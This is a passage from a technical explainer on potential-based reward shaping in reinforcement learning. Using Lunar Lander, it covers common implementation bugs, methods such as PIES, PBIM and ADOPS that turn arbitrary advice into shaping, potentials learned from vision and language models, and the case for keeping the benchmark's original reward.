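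The fix is to apply the shaping outside the loop that repeats the action. The loop adds up the base rewards, and the code outside it calculates γΦ(s') − Φ(s) once, where s and s' are consecutive states in which the agent chooses an action. If the episode terminates during the loop, Φ(s') is zero as usual. The first test detects the mistake if the tester adds up the rewards as the agent receives them.

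A change of γ can cause similar trouble, because γ is now part of the reward. Suppose someone raises the agent's γ from 0.99 to 0.999 but leaves 0.99 in the wrapper. Each step then includes an extra

(0.99 − 0.999)·Φ(s')

which is +1.27 points at the starting height. Leaving γ out altogether, as the original code does, gives an extra −0.14 at the same height. The outdated value makes an error nine times as large, and in the more harmful direction, because it rewards staying far from the pad. After fuel, hovering forever would be worth about 1,100 points.

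The agent and the wrapper should therefore read γ from the same setting. Learners that reuse old experience should store the base rewards and states and calculate the shaping at each use, so that a new γ applies to all stored experience. Agents trained with different γ still have different shaped rewards, so they should be compared only on the base reward.

### Starting from advice that isn't a potential

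Some guidance is hard to write as a potential, such as a bonus for a particular action (firing the main engine near the ground, for example) or for exploring unfamiliar states. Several methods accept any bonus and are designed to keep the original optimal policy.

An early method learned a potential from the advice while the agent was training. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found a mistake in its proof. The learned potential depends on the action, so the agent has to correct for it when choosing what to do. The original proof made this correction with the potential's starting value, zero, instead of its current value. On a grid of four cells, with advice that led away from the goal, agents using the original method never learned the best route. Agents that used the current value did learn it, but good advice then slowed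 their learning.

Behboudian and colleagues' own method, *policy invariant explicit shaping* (PIES), leaves the reward alone. The agent keeps one table of estimates for the base reward and a second for the advice. It chooses the action with the highest value of

(base estimate) + ξ · (advice estimate)

where ξ starts at 1 and falls to 0 over a fixed number of episodes. After that, the agent acts only on what it has learned about the base reward, so it should find the same optimum as a learner without advice, provided that such a learner would find it. In Lunar Lander, "10 points per leg at every step" would be a disastrous reward, but as advice under PIES it could only mislead the agent for a while.

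With good advice, PIES learned faster than an agent without advice on a 20×20 grid and on the pole-balancing task. The best fade length on the small grid was 50 episodes for good advice and 5 for bad advice, so a designer who doesn't know how good the advice is can't use these results to choose between them.

*Potential-based intrinsic motivation* (PBIM), from *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, gives the bonus as usual and subtracts all of it on the last step. This preserves the optimal policies if episodes end and no bonus depends on the agent's later actions. But the last step is discounted more than earlier ones, so the penalty has to be scaled up to cancel early bonuses exactly. With γ = 0.99 and an episode of 1,000 steps, each point of discounted bonus requires a final penalty of about 23,000 points. With γ = 0.999, the penalty is about 2.7 points.

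*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which an agent rarely scores by chance. The original exploration bonus rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar screens. With PBIM applied to that bonus, the agents never scored.

The ADOPS method changes a bonus only when the bonus would change which action is best. The agent estimates the future base reward and the future bonus separately. If an action is worse than the current policy on the base reward but the bonus would make up for it, ADOPS lowers the bonus until the action is slightly worse again. If an action is at least as good on the base reward but the bonus makes it look worse, ADOPS raises the bonus.

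In the three-state lander with γ = 0.9, climbing back from Low is worth 8.1 and landing is worth 10. A bonus of 3 would make climbing the better choice, so ADOPS would cut the bonus to just under 1.9. This is close to the idea behind Skalse and colleagues' test for a single task, but ADOPS uses estimates that improve during training and doesn't require the best actions in advance.

Forbes and colleagues proved that ADOPS preserves the optimal policies if the estimates are exact and the learner doesn't settle on a policy that changing one action in one state would clearly improve. In practice, the estimates are poor at first, so the guarantee applies only once they have converged.

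In the game, all versions of ADOPS did better than PIES, PBIM and a related method that takes each bonus back after a short delay. Only one version, which phases the corrections in gradually, was significantly better than the plain exploration bonus (p = 0.038). PIES did well until its bonus had nearly faded out and then got much worse, presumably because the agent still needed the bonus to explore. Lunar Lander is much easier to explore, and the ordinary potential already gives useful guidance there, so these methods are largely unnecessary.

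### Potentials from language and vision models

If a model writes the whole reward, as in the experiments by Wang and colleagues, nothing guarantees that the optimal policy stays the same. It is safer to let the model supply only Φ, while fixed code takes the difference and sets the final potential to zero. A bad Φ can then slow learning but can't change the optimal policy.

Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, used a vision-language model to train a potential for simulated robot arms. Given two images and a short description of the goal, the model chose the image that showed more progress. A second network learned a score from these choices. The potential is this score scaled between 0 and 0.9, so that it stays below the reward of 1 for reaching the goal. It is zero in terminal states. The potential changes during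 training, which the theory allows, and the program recalculates the shaping rewards of stored experience after each change.

Across seven tasks, the model chose correctly between 48% and 75% of the time, while always picking the first image would have been right 49.5% of the time. The agents still learned faster with shaping than without it, but only slightly faster in tasks where the model's choices were no better than chance. Adding the same kind of learned score directly to the reward made agents worse in three of the five main tasks.

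Müller and Kudenko also replaced the model with artificial labels that were always wrong. Agents trained with these labels learned slowly at first but eventually did better than agents without shaping, perhaps because the wrong guidance still made them explore more. All of these results were measured on the base reward. But episodes ended only after a fixed number of steps, so the experiments don't show how well a learned potential works when episodes can end in a crash.

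Hounwanou and colleagues let a language model score how close the agent is to its current subgoal, such as picking up a key, and use that score as the potential. Their proof covers a potential that depends on the state s and the subgoal g, but their algorithm doesn't quite match it. On each step it adds

γΦ(s', g) − Φ(s, g)

and then may switch to a new subgoal g'. The next step subtracts Φ(s', g'), which the agent never received. If the old subgoal was nearly complete and the new one has barely begun, the agent keeps a bonus for the switch. Using γΦ(s', g') in the first term would fix this, as would setting the final potential to zero. Hounwanou and colleagues turned the shaping off in their training runs to save computing time, so it's unknown how well it would have helped.

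### The case for keeping the original reward

Correcting the reward would change the benchmark. The Farama Foundation counts an episode as solved at 200 points, but the corrected base reward can't exceed 100, so even a perfect landing wouldn't count as solved. New scores wouldn't be comparable with published ones, and the maintainers would have to release a new version of the task, as they did in 2024 for two bug fixes that didn't change the reward.

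The maintainers would also have to choose one γ for everyone. The undiscounted difference gives every agent the same reward, and people score the task without discounting. For an agent with γ = 0.999, leaving γ out of the shaping makes little difference. The potential left over at the end of an episode makes the lander aim for the pad and ranks a slow crash above a fast one, and most designers would want both effects. A reward that meets the guarantee exactly might not train better. Jeon and colleagues left γ out of their humanoid's shaping because training was less stable with it.

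The original reward is therefore the right one for comparing algorithms. The corrected version is more useful to someone who wants to study shaping, or to change γ or the weights in Φ without also changing the task. They can train with the wrapper and also test the finished policy on the unmodified task, so that its score can be compared with other people's.

The base return and the official score will differ slightly, because the corrected reward treats all landings between the flags as equally good. A lander that comes to rest at x = 0.19 has the same base return as one that burns the same fuel and lands at the centre, but its official score is about 212 points instead of 231, which still counts as solved.
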